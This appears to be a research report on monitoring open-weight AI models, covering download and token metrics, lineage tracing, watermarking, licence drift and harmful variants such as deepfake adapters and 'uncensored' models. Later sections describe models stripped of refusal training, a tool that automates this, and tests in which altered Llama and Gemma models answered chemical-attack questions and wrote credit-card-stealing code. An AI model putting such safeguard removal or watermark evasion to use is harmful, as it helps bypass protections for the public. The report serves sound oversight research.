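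The Qwen model family passed Meta's Llama in downloads in September 2025 and reached 942.1 million by March 2026, when Llama had 476.0 million. Small models account for much of Qwen's lead. In February 2026 six Qwen3 models, the largest with 8 billion weights, had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than all the tracked models of OpenAI, Mistral, NVIDIA, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights received about three-quarters of downloads across the whole list. They are cheaper to run, which attracts users but also leads programmers to use them in automated tests.

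To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM). They sort models into seven size classes and compare each new model with popular models of its class at the same number of days after release:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D(m, t) is the number of downloads that model m has accumulated t days after release. C₁₀(b, t) is the tenth-highest download count at that age among leading models in size class b. A score above 1 means that the model has more downloads than this cut-off. The tenth-highest count is more stable than the average, which a single very popular model can raise by roughly a factor of ten.

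Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had about 166,000 downloads after seven days. The cut-off for models with 1 to 5 billion weights was about 24,000. Lambert and Brand divided the unrounded figures to get a score of 6.97. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had 429,000 downloads at the same age and scored 19.19. Someone monitoring new releases could use such a score to notice within a week that a model was spreading unusually fast for its size.

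Low early scores are less informative. DeepSeek V3.2 scored only 0.59 after 90 days, with 648,000 downloads. By 23 May 2026, its total had reached 16 million, the fourth-highest in its size class. A late surge like this could reflect new users or a popular program that began fetching the model automatically. RAM can't be used to distinguish between the two because it is a ratio of two download counts and keeps the flaws of both.

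### Counting derivatives

A derivative is better evidence of active interest than a download, because its creator did more than fetch a file. The usual way to count derivatives is to read the base_model tag on their pages, which uploaders can use to name the model they started from. *The ATOM Report* counts a derivative if its tag names a model on the report's list and it has more than five lifetime downloads. The report excludes conversions to GGUF and to MLX, another format for running models locally, because these repackage a model without adapting it.

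On this count, Chinese models were the base for 10 per cent of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70 per cent in February 2026. European models fell from a peak of 58 per cent to 4. Qwen alone accounted for 69 per cent in February 2026, up from 1 per cent in January 2024, while Meta fell from a peak of 44 per cent to 11. The five-download test is a weak filter for junk. Spam uploads produced a spike in June 2024, the same month the report first shows Qwen as the leading base model.

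By August 2026, Hugging Face had counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models, according to Constellation Research. That month Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Alibaba may have included other platforms, such as its own ModelScope, or used a looser definition. Its claim of 3 billion downloads in six months is also hard to reconcile with independent figures. *The ATOM Report* counts 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, a month with a major release, and six months at that rate would total about 920 million. Later growth and downloads on other platforms might explain some of the difference, but a regulator shouldn't treat a company's own total and an independent count as interchangeable.

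Even the independent count depends on definitions. The hub has 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models. If Hugging Face's figure includes them, they make up 19 per cent of it, but *The ATOM Report* would leave them all out.

The larger weakness is that uploaders fill in the tag themselves. They can leave it blank or name the wrong model, and someone who has removed a model's safeguards may not want to disclose which model they modified. Researchers can sometimes infer a model's parent from its weights, but the large counts rely on what uploaders declare. No public count includes the versions that companies and individuals keep private. The counts also treat a derivative that its maker has abandoned the same as one with a million users.

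### Counting tokens

Token counts are a closer measure of use, because an inference host processes tokens only when a person or program runs a model. The best-known public figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 300 models from over 60 providers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through the service. The researchers worked at OpenRouter and at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. They had records of when each request arrived, which model handled it and how many tokens it used, but they did not have the text.

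Open-weight models had grown to about a third of OpenRouter's traffic by late 2025. Chinese open-weight models rose from as little as 1.2 per cent of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks. Over the year, they averaged 13.0 per cent, and open-weight models from elsewhere averaged 13.7 per cent. Traffic jumped when a strong new model came out and stayed higher in the following weeks, which the researchers took as a sign of lasting use.

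The table below sets these figures beside the download and derivative figures from *The ATOM Report*. The derivative shares for DeepSeek and Mistral are upper limits calculated from the totals for China and Europe.

| Model family | Hugging Face downloads | Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | OpenRouter tokens, November 2024 to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 942.1 million (to March 2026) | 69% | 5.59 trillion |
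| Llama | 476.0 million (to March 2026) | 11% | 3.96 trillion |
| DeepSeek | 128.2 million (to January 2026) | about 2% at most | 14.37 trillion |
| Mistral | 124.3 million (to January 2026) | about 4% at most | 2.92 trillion |

Qwen has several times as many downloads as DeepSeek but well under half as many tokens, probably because of model size. DeepSeek's best-known model, R1, has 671 billion weights, so most people who want it use a host, which adds few downloads. Qwen offers many small models that people can run, adapt and test on their own machines. Lambert and Brand say that all available usage data correlates strongly with Hugging Face downloads. Their claim fits the shift from American to Chinese models well, but it fits the ranking of individual families much less well.

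Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash is an even clearer case. It came out in December 2025, and by January it accounted for 27.2 per cent of the open-model tokens in OpenRouter's figures. This was one of the fastest rises of that winter, but anyone monitoring only Hugging Face would have missed it because downloads there showed no comparable increase.

OpenRouter's figures are also distorted. *The ATOM Report* received data on only the ten most used open models each month, and in that data Meta's share falls from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August. The zero means that no Meta model made the top ten, and people may well have kept using Llama through OpenRouter. The figures also count tokens, which measure the amount of text processed, so a coding agent that rereads a large project at every step can add more to the total in an afternoon than a casual user does in a year.

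Researchers also disagree about how well OpenRouter represents wider use. Aubakirova and colleagues call it representative because it is large and used in many countries, with more than half of usage coming from outside the United States. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data because they thought that its selection of models and its user base were limited, and that its figures favour models that customers cannot easily get from other services. The second objection is hard to answer from OpenRouter's own data, which excludes customers who go directly to a developer or host and anyone running a model on their own hardware. Mozilla's 2026 report on open-source AI, which the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* summarises, puts open models at 20 per cent of tokens and 4 per cent of revenue. The token share is well below the one-third on OpenRouter, so even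 the overall balance between open and closed models remains uncertain.

### Which questions the counts can answer

These measures are useful for comparisons within a single source. They can show which model families developers build on, whether a new model is spreading faster than earlier ones of its size, and whether the leading suppliers are changing. A public body with enough staff to test twenty models could use them to decide which ones to test. Trends are more reliable than totals, because an error that stays constant from month to month distorts a total much more than it distorts the direction of change. A trend should still be checked against a second measure when the kind of error might have changed, as when coding agents began downloading models in large numbers.

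None of the counts measures how many people use a model. In the formula N × p × h for widespread harms, downloads are weak evidence of N and don't measure p or h.

Little information is collected about who downloads a model. Some publishers gate their models, and Longpre and colleagues found that gated models accounted for about 3.6 per cent of downloads in 2025. Most of those models only required users to accept conditions. Models whose publishers also asked users to share information about themselves accounted for 1.2 per cent of downloads. OpenRouter has more information about its customers, but Aubakirova and colleagues used billing addresses to determine their countries, and a company's billing address may be far from the people using its account.

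OpenRouter also has some information about purpose. Software classifies a random sample of about 0.25 per cent of prompts and responses by subject, using up to the first 1,000 characters of the prompt. The sample comes from customers who agreed to this in return for a discount. The labels, such as programming, roleplay or translation, describe topics, so a request for a program that scans a network gets the same label whether it comes from the network's administrator or from somebody planning to break in. People with something to hide can also keep their prompts out of the sample by declining the discount.

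*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the US government's main study of monitoring. Written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it draws on three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. To keep the task manageable, the study covers only the monitoring of an AI system and the components it interacts with directly, and expressly excludes measurements of model adoption and diffusion. It therefore offers no method for the ecosystem monitoring that GitHub had proposed to another Commerce Department agency two years earlier.

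Its findings on individual systems are still relevant because they cover information that download counts omit. Workshop participants wanted to know who was using a system, since use by children or doctors changes what is at stake, but said they lacked ways to find out without collecting identifying information. Rao and colleagues also describe a limited understanding of users' intentions, even where a company can analyse conversations on its own service. They found that information sharing between companies was immature. A developer often doesn't know how another firm's customers use its model unless that firm monitors that use and shares what it learns. Firms have few incentives to do so, and privacy commitments to their customers may forbid it.

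All of these difficulties arise even when a company runs the system and could in principle keep records, but with open-weight models there may be no such company. Rao and colleagues heard from participants that these models are harder to monitor, and the papers they reviewed attributed this to the lack of any central party that could observe use. Better data-sharing agreements could combine the information that hubs and inference hosts already have, but would add little about models that people run on their own computers.

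## Tracing modified copies to their source

Counts of downloads and derivatives are useful for monitoring only if the observer knows which model each file contains. Hugging Face identifies a repository by its uploader and a name the uploader chooses, so the name may not reveal where the weights came from. This matters when researchers discover a serious flaw in a popular base model, because models built on it may have the same flaw. Tse and colleagues point out that a fix for an open-weight model works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it. To warn those developers, someone must first work out which models descend from the flawed one.

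### What uploaders declare

A model's lineage is the chain of descent that links it to its base model. Uploaders can record it in the base_model tag and describe it in the model card, a page of text about the model. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that uploaders had named a parent for fewer than 30 per cent of the about 1.5 million models then on the hub. The figure does not separate undeclared derivatives from models that have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch.

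Estimates differ on how many models have a card. Horwitz and colleagues say in one place that over half of models have no card and in another that over 60 per cent have none, whereas *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found cards for 67 per cent of 1.86 million models. That count came a few months later and included cards as short as 11 characters, so part of the difference may come from what counts as documentation.

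Researchers can fill some gaps from the files themselves. Longpre and colleagues raised the share of models with a known size from 23.6 to 98 per cent by estimating the number of weights from file sizes. A model's parent is harder to identify. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used the tags, links and phrases such as "fine-tuned from" in model cards, and endings in repository names that indicate quantisation. They extracted 1,033,781 pairs of a model and its parent from 2,142,823 public repositories, collected in October 2025. Some models have several parents, so this method found a parent for at most 48 per cent of repositories.

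Xu and colleagues checked their program on 417 repositories by comparing its results with GPT-5's reading of the same pages. About 94 per cent of the links it reported were correct, and it found about 94 per cent of the links that GPT-5 found. Where GPT-5 found no parent, the program agreed only 68.9 per cent of the time and assigned a parent to the remaining repositories, nearly a third. These figures measure how well the program reads a page, not whether the page is accurate or complete.

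Undeclared derivatives can badly distort a family's download totals. Horwitz and colleagues found that for half of the models with known descendants, the descendants together had more downloads than the model itself. Deletions also leave gaps in the record. Of 33,870 models listed as sources for other models, 1,612 were no longer on the hub. One of them, a copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, still had 3,038 references to its deleted page.

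### Comparing weights

Horwitz and colleagues propose a "model atlas", a graph in which each point is a model and each arrow runs from a parent to a model made from it. They fill in missing arrows by comparing weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a derivative stays numerically close to its parent. The distance between models i and j is

D(i, j) = ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

The program compares two models by subtracting each weight of one from the corresponding weight of the other, squaring the differences and adding them up. A neuron is a small unit of the network with its own set of weights. Using only 100 neurons from each model is nearly as accurate as using them all, and takes much less computation.

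The program groups models that are close together into families, then goes through each family in order of upload date to look for each model's parent. The closest model is often not the parent, because an exact copy of a base model is as close to the derivatives as the base model itself, and a quantised copy is almost as close. The program therefore assumes that neither kind of copy has children. In the documented part of the hub, 99.41 per cent of quantised models had none. The program uses upload dates to decide which model in a pair is the parent, because the parent appeared first in 99.73 per cent of more than 400,000 documented pairs.

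Dates also help distinguish successive versions of one model from separate models that share a parent. Developers sometimes publish a series of versions saved during one training run, each descended from the one before. At other times they train several models from the same parent with slightly different settings, and these siblings can be closer to one another than to the parent. If models with closer weights are also closer in time, the program treats them as a series. Otherwise it links the new model to the oldest of its near neighbours.

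In tests by Horwitz and colleagues, the method identified the correct parent for 78.9 per cent of models in a Qwen family, 80.4 per cent in a Llama family and 85.1 per cent in a Stable Diffusion family. The figures for an earlier method based on weights were 32.8, 19.3 and 50.5 per cent, respectively. Much of the improvement came from knowing how people use hubs, since accuracy on the Llama family fell to 36.6 per cent without the rule about quantised copies.

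Each test covered a single family, so even a wrong answer identified a related model. That error hardly matters to someone tracing a flaw in the base model, but it would mislead someone trying to find which intermediate version first lost its safeguards. The tests also provide little evidence of how often the method would place an unrelated model in a family, the error that would worry a monitor most. The correct answers came from documented relationships, so the accuracy figures do not cover models whose origins were deliberately concealed, which may also have been altered more.

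Comparing weights requires the model files, which a hub has but an outside investigator of an inference host does not. The method works well for ordinary fine-tuning and quantisation. For merged models, Horwitz and colleagues relied on the parents' names, which merging software typically writes into the model card, so undeclared merges remain hard to trace. They also left distillation to future research. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs, and the two may share no weights.

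### Comparing outputs

An investigator who can only send prompts to a model can still compare its answers with those of a suspected parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a statistical test. Call the suspected parent f and the model under investigation g. The tester sends both of them the same T short random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation, and looks only at the first token of each reply. Their similarity is

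μ = (number of prompts on which f and g give the same first token) / T

μ is hard to interpret by itself, because unrelated models trained on similar text often agree. So the tester also measures how often g agrees with each of a set of control models, which resemble f in purpose but are not ancestors of g. The tester concludes that g descends from f only if g agrees with f significantly more often than with every control.

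Suppose that over 1,000 prompts g agrees with f 600 times and with the closest control 420 times. The standard test for a difference between two proportions gives

z = (0.60 − 0.42) / √(2 × 0.51 × 0.49 / 1,000) ≈ 8

A gap of eight standard errors is far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts. But ten controls require ten comparisons, and each one adds to the risk of a false finding, so Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm-Bonferroni correction. It sorts the ten p-values (the probabilities of seeing gaps this large by chance) and requires the smallest to be no more than 0.05/10, the next no more than 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. If all ten pass, the test reports a match. The correction keeps the overall risk of a false finding by chance at or below 5 per cent.

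In a trial on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 90 to 95 per cent of the matches the test reported were correct (its precision), and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true derivatives (its recall). None of the models had more than 4 billion weights, so the results do not show how the test performs on the largest open-weight models, which have hundreds of times as many.

The 5 per cent limit covers only errors due to chance. Two medical models trained on much the same data may agree unusually often even though neither descends from the other. Badly chosen controls can also mislead: if f writes computer code and the controls are general-purpose models, the ordinary agreement between any two coding models can look like descent. Heavy further training can make the test miss real descent by removing the resemblance it relies on. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that whoever modified the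 model did not know about the test and did not try to evade it.

*Stemma* (2026), a newer method, makes the slightly weaker assumption that the provider of the suspect model may know how the method works in general but not which prompts the tester will send. A public monitor therefore could not publish its test prompts without weakening the test. The method needs the source model's scores for possible next tokens, but only text from the suspect model. This suits a developer who wants to know whether an inference host is running a version of the developer's model under another name.

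### Signals placed before release

Developers can make copies easier to trace by adding a signal to the model before they publish it. To plant a fingerprint, a developer trains the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, and later sends that prompt to any model it suspects of being a copy. A developer can also add a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's text that lets an investigator trace the text without access to the model.

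Companies with closed models can add a watermark using separate software that adjusts the model's word choices as it writes. This fails for an open-weight model because users run it themselves and can leave the software out. *Mark Your LLM* (2025) therefore lists, as a basic requirement, that the watermark be in the weights. The watermark should also leave the quality of the text largely unaffected and survive common attempts to remove it. A developer who only wants to recognise its own model can use a signal that appears on a few prompts, but tracing generated text requires one that appears on as many prompts as possible.

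A common watermark design uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half and makes the model slightly favour one half. Without the watermark, about 100 of every 200 tokens should come from the favoured half. The chance of finding 130 or more is about 1 in 75,000 if each token is independent of the others. Tokens in real text are not quite independent, so a careful detector has to correct for repeated phrases and similar patterns.

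Such a signal may not survive changes to the model. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether the existing watermarks for open models, and a new variant of their own, remain after someone modifies the model, and concluded that "no watermark is truly durable". Tse and colleagues likewise warn that users can remove labels built into weights by fine-tuning or editing the model.

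*OpenStamp* (2026) puts the watermark in the unembedding layer, the last part of the model, which turns its internal numbers into a score for each possible token. The paper reports better detection than earlier methods and greater resistance to paraphrasing and fine-tuning. But it leaves detection with statistical guarantees to future work, so a monitor could not calculate in advance how many false matches to expect. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) addresses the separate problem of merging.

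Even a permanent watermark would have limited use for monitoring a hub. It would not cover models already circulating without one, or new models from developers who chose not to take part. A mark placed by the original developer would also identify the base model but not who modified it or how.

### False matches in a routine scan

A test that works well on a few hundred models can perform badly on a whole hub. Suppose a platform wants to find every descendant of one base model among two million models, of which 10,000 are descendants. Assume that the test finds 85 per cent of the descendants, the middle of the range that Nikolić and colleagues report, and wrongly matches 5 per cent of the other models. For simplicity, assume that it works on every type of model.

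The scan finds 0.85 × 10,000 = 8,500 true descendants. It also produces 0.05 × 1,990,000 = 99,500 false matches, so fewer than 8 in every 100 matches are correct. Lower error rates change the result a great deal:

| False-match rate | False matches | True matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99,500 | 8,500 | 8% |
| 1% | 19,900 | 8,500 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 1,990 | 8,500 | 81% |
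| 0.01% | 199 | 8,500 | 98% |

The first row is consistent with the precision of 90 to 95 per cent in the published tests, because precision depends on how common derivatives are among the models tested. Derivatives made up 383 of the 531 models in the larger of the two benchmarks, but make up only one in 200 in this scan.

The real false-match rate is unknown. Five per cent is an upper limit on errors due to chance, and the actual rate for most unrelated models is probably well below it because the suspected parent must beat every control. Similar training data could raise the rate above 5 per cent for models in the same specialised field. A benchmark of 531 models is too small to show whether the rate is nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. A scan of this size would produce about 20,000 false matches at the first rate and about 200 at the second.

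Horwitz and colleagues put new uploads at more than 100,000 a month. At a 5 per cent false-match rate, these would add about 5,000 false matches a month for each base model the platform tracks.

A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. Applying one with the same two rates to the 108,000 matches would leave 7,225 true matches and 4,975 false ones, so about 59 per cent would be correct. But if two unrelated models give similar answers because they learned from the same data, a second test of outputs will probably match them too. Comparing weights is a better follow-up on a hub, because the platform already has the files and the comparison uses different evidence. The platform can also save effort by testing only models with the right architecture, or only those whose downloads have risen sharply. A match is a good reason for someone to examine a model, but weak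 grounds for removing it automatically.

### How traits change over generations

When uploaders declare a parent model, researchers can assemble the links into family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* describes one that began with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contained 147 models in five generations. IBM's model had eighteen direct descendants, five fine-tuned and thirteen quantised, and only two of the fine-tuned ones had descendants of their own. Some families on the hub run to nearly 40 generations, but this is unusual. In an analysis of over 314,000 models, Horwitz and colleagues found that more than 96 per cent of computer-vision models were one step from the base model. Among language models, 55 per cent were one step away and just over 5 per cent were five or more steps away.

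*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* also compared the descriptive data of related models. Models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random changes by each uploader should have produced the opposite result, which suggests that uploaders tend to make the same kinds of change.

In 320,065 pairs of a parent model and a model derived from it, the derivative had a different licence from its parent in 14.98 per cent of cases. About 84 per cent of these changes fitted a single ordering of licences, broadly from restrictive to permissive. Google's Gemma licence, for example, prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. When a derivative of a Gemma model has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such terms. Some uploaders may have had permission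 to change the terms, but in many cases the new licence appears to contradict the old one.

Derivatives also tend to be less well documented than their parents. A child's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives have cards with phrases that suggest they were generated automatically. The study covers only declared relationships, and uploaders who declare a parent probably document their models better than those who do not.

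A monitor can often guess a missing licence from a model's siblings. When Horwitz and colleagues assigned each model the most common licence among its siblings, they were right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent when they used the most common licence overall. This method predicts which licence the uploader would have listed, which may differ from what the original developer allows. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) addresses this by checking each neighbouring pair of licences in a lineage for conflicts, such as a licence that forbids derivatives followed by a different licence. Labels such as "gpl" or "cc" make conflicts harder to check because they do not specify which version's terms apply.

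### How far use restrictions survive

Xu and colleagues tracked licence restrictions meant to prevent harmful uses, such as surveillance or writing malware, through the models' family trees. They started from 1,916 base models with such restrictions and traced 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away. A program classified each licence by looking for prohibitions combined with mentions of specific harms. On 200 licence texts that the researchers had checked, 96 per cent of the licences it marked as restrictive were correctly marked, and it found 91 per cent of all the restrictive ones.

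The share of descendants still showing a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. Starting from 100 per cent, that leaves about 59 per cent after one step, 35 per cent after two and 20 per cent after three. Each derivative inherits the model's abilities through the weights, but a restriction remains visible only if each new uploader repeats it.

The researchers also asked how often public information was enough to work out which restrictions applied to a model. It was enough for 38 per cent of models one step from the base, somewhat more than half at some of the next few steps, 26 per cent at six steps and 9 per cent at seven. They define the "governance horizon" as the first step at which this share falls to 20 per cent or less, which puts it at seven steps. A cut-off of 40 per cent would put it at one step, which is arguably the more useful result because most descendants are only a few steps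 from their base model.

Errors in the lineage data may exaggerate the decline. If the program wrongly links a restricted base model to an unrelated model with no restriction, the restriction appears to have been dropped. The program assigned parents to nearly a third of the models that should have had none, so some of the measured loss probably comes from such errors. They seem unlikely to explain most of it, because about 94 per cent of the links were correct and the separate study of licence changes found a drift in the same direction.

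Merging complicates this further because a merged model's parents can have conflicting licence terms. Xu and colleagues examined 3,304 merged models with at least one restricted parent. Of those whose parents' terms conflicted, 6.6 per cent had a permissive licence, as did 4.5 per cent of those whose parents were all restricted. The difference is small, and they could not fully rule out that it reflects the age of the models.

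For comparison, Xu and colleagues examined the Python Package Index (PyPI), a large collection of software whose packages list the other packages they need in machine-readable form. They scored licences from 0 for fully permissive to 1 for the strictest requirements to share source code. When they started from packages with a score of 1, the average score fell to 0.53 after one dependency step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. They conclude that openness itself does not cause the collapse seen among models. The comparison is suggestive at best, because it uses a different measure and a package that depends on another is not a modified copy of it.

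The legal obligation still applies when a restriction is missing, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, but it is harder to discover, both for a developer who wants to comply and for anyone checking compliance. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes informational, normative and legal measures for developers and platforms, but says these measures would also need technical ways of detecting misuse and robust enforcement.

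Xu and colleagues simulated rules that a hub could adopt to restore missing licence information. Under one rule, a model without a licence inherited the strictest terms among its ancestors. Applying this rule to half of the models with missing information left the horizon at seven steps, and only near-complete enforcement changed it reliably. Many of these models have no ancestor with a known licence, so they had nothing to inherit. Requiring every targeted model to have a licence worked better, extending the average horizon to 8.5 steps at 50 per cent enforcement and 19.8 at 75 per cent, though the second figure varied widely between runs.

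Part of that improvement arises because the simulation gives a restrictive licence by default to any model whose ancestors' licence terms are unknown, whatever those terms really were. If an uploader concealed a model's parent, the model's page would then show a licence, but the parent would still be unknown.

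## What monitoring has found about harmful variants

GitHub's fourth premise is that people can learn something about risk by observing how models spread. Download counts and family trees give this only weak support, because they don't distinguish a translation model from a fraud tool. A few research groups have searched the hubs for derivatives linked to harm, which they usually call variants. Most of this work concerns image models adapted to depict real people, and language models republished after someone removed their training to refuse dangerous requests.

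### Image models that depict real people

A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or recording of a real person that appears authentic. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched for models made to produce them. They began with Civitai, a hub that specialises in image models and lets uploaders tag their work. They used the site's API to collect every model tagged "Celebrity" from the hub's launch in November 2022 to December 2024, which yielded 34,439 models with 14,908,183 downloads in total. The paper's introduction slightly overstates the downloads as more than 15 million. Four-fifths of the models were LoRA adapters, and uploaders usually named a model after the person it depicted.

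These downloads are spread across many variants. The average variant had about 430, and the 100 most popular together had 1.43 million, just under 10 per cent of the total. Downloads on Hugging Face as a whole are far more concentrated, so tracking only the most popular models is a reasonable way to follow general adoption there. On Civitai, the same approach would miss most deepfake downloads, because people want pictures of thousands of different individuals.

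Of the 100 most popular variants, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Not everyone depicted was famous. More than a thousand variants had a tag referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. The uploads came from 2,804 accounts, almost half of which had posted a single variant. One account had posted 975.

Because tags depend on uploaders' honesty, Hawkins and colleagues also labelled a second sample by hand. It contained 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face whose names referred to Stable Diffusion or to Flux, an image model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. They left out rarely used models and plain copies of the base models. Judging by names and descriptions, they found 1,884 deepfake variants on Civitai (18 per cent of the models examined there) and 197 on Hugging Face (4 per cent). The total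 is 2,081, although one table in the paper gives 2,083. About 96 per cent of these variants depicted women. By December 2024, 44.3 per cent of the new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted identifiable people.

Hawkins and colleagues did not run any of the models, to avoid creating more deepfakes, so they could not measure how realistic the pictures were or how many users made sexual ones. Tags give some indication of purpose. Of the "Celebrity" variants, 14.5 per cent also had the tag "sexy", but only 0.2 per cent had "nude". Civitai banned sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags whatever they expected users to do, so the low figure for "nude" may reflect the ban more than how people used the variants.

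### Abuse imagery found online

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and assesses child sexual abuse material, counts the images and videos themselves. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025, 14 per cent more than the year before. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. Reports to the charity containing such imagery rose 154 per cent, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

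Over the same two years, growth was 14 per cent, 154 per cent or about 26,000 per cent, depending on the measure. If the IWF counted both years in the same way, the number of still images must have fallen from about 7,000 to about 4,600. The IWF cautions that its figures depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports, so offenders may not have made fewer still images.

The IWF also points out that open-source video models became much more widely available during 2025. The timing is consistent with those models having caused some of the increase in videos, but the totals do not show how many videos came from them. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes how offenders can fine-tune models on photographs of real abuse, which victimises the children in them again. Such a model has done harm before anyone downloads it, so its download count is a poor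 guide to how serious it is.

### Language models without refusals

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for text-generating models whose names, tags or model cards contained words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" or "roleplay". By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, about 0.4 per cent of the models on the hub. Excluding 837 repositories with no download figure, they had 43.1 million downloads in total, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

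Five accounts served 60.6 per cent of the downloads. The abstract gives a similar share for the top 5 per cent of accounts, which would be 65 accounts, but the detailed results show it was five. The keyword search probably also included some models with their safeguards intact, since people make roleplay models for games and fiction. It missed altered models whose uploaders described them in other words.

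To see what the labels meant in practice, Sokhansanj gave 50 prompts to 20 of these models and to five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied at least partly with 80.0 per cent of the prompts, compared with 19.2 per cent for the unmodified ones. Sokhansanj used GPT-5 to grade the answers. In a sample of 300, its grades matched Sokhansanj's judgement of whether the model had complied 99.7 per cent of the time.

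A gap this large suggests that the labels are usually accurate. The 80 per cent figure is a less clear measure of danger. Some prompts were requests for a phishing script or drug-making instructions, while others tested Chinese restrictions on political speech, including a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. The grading also measured compliance, and a model can comply with a request for malware by writing code that does not work.

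A newer count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), separates altered models from repackaged copies of them. It covers uploads to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers searched for keywords, listed everything published by 15 prolific accounts, and used GPT-5 to sort the resulting 17,727 repositories. GPT-5 rejected 30.3 per cent as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies, about half of them made by three accounts. New originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after November 2025, when a free tool that automated the removal of safeguards appeared. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgement, so its error rate is unknown.

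The two studies disagree about how much the repackaged copies matter. 10a Labs considers repackaging the step that makes an altered model available at scale. In Sokhansanj's data, quantised versions made up 47.5 per cent of repositories but received only 10.1 per cent of downloads. The download figure is doubtful, because the account that 10a Labs lists as the largest repackager received 21.5 per cent of all downloads in Sokhansanj's data, more than any other account. Sokhansanj's program relied on labels and counted models without one as unquantised, so it may have misclassified many quantised copies.

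Other counts use different definitions. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the American radio network NPR, reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one method in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times article republished in full by The Irish Times, reports that, according to the automated tool's creator, people had made over 3,500 models with it and downloaded them 13 million times.

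| Source | Latest data | What it counted | Number | Downloads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories matching keywords, including copies | 8,608 | 43.1 million | Keywords catch some unaltered models and miss some altered ones |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Original altered models; compressed copies | 3,471; 8,164 | – | No human check of the sorting |
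| WYSU | May 2026 | Models altered by one method | Over 6,000 | – | Omits other methods |
| The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with one tool | Over 3,500 | 13 million | The toolmaker's own claim |

Adding these numbers could count some models more than once, because the same model can appear in multiple rows. They all show that altered models have become much more common, but none is a reliable total.

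The Financial Times also ran tests with Alice, a company that evaluates the safety of AI models for their developers. The newspaper removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The original model had refused a question about a lethal poison, but the altered one answered it. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. Google said that all open models face this problem and that it evaluates its own thoroughly before launch.

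The tests are good evidence that removing safeguards now takes little skill, but weaker evidence of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. The newspaper reported that the models answered, but did not say whether the answers were correct or more useful than search engine results.

### What a description reveals about purpose

If a model is named after an actress and its page shows sample pictures of her, an observer can conclude that downloaders are able to make realistic pictures of her, even without knowing anything about them. She has probably not agreed to this, since Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent in any of the model cards they examined. Some users may only want harmless fan art, and nobody knows what share of them make sexual images. Even so, a rise in downloads of such variants is reasonable evidence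 that people are making more unauthorised pictures.

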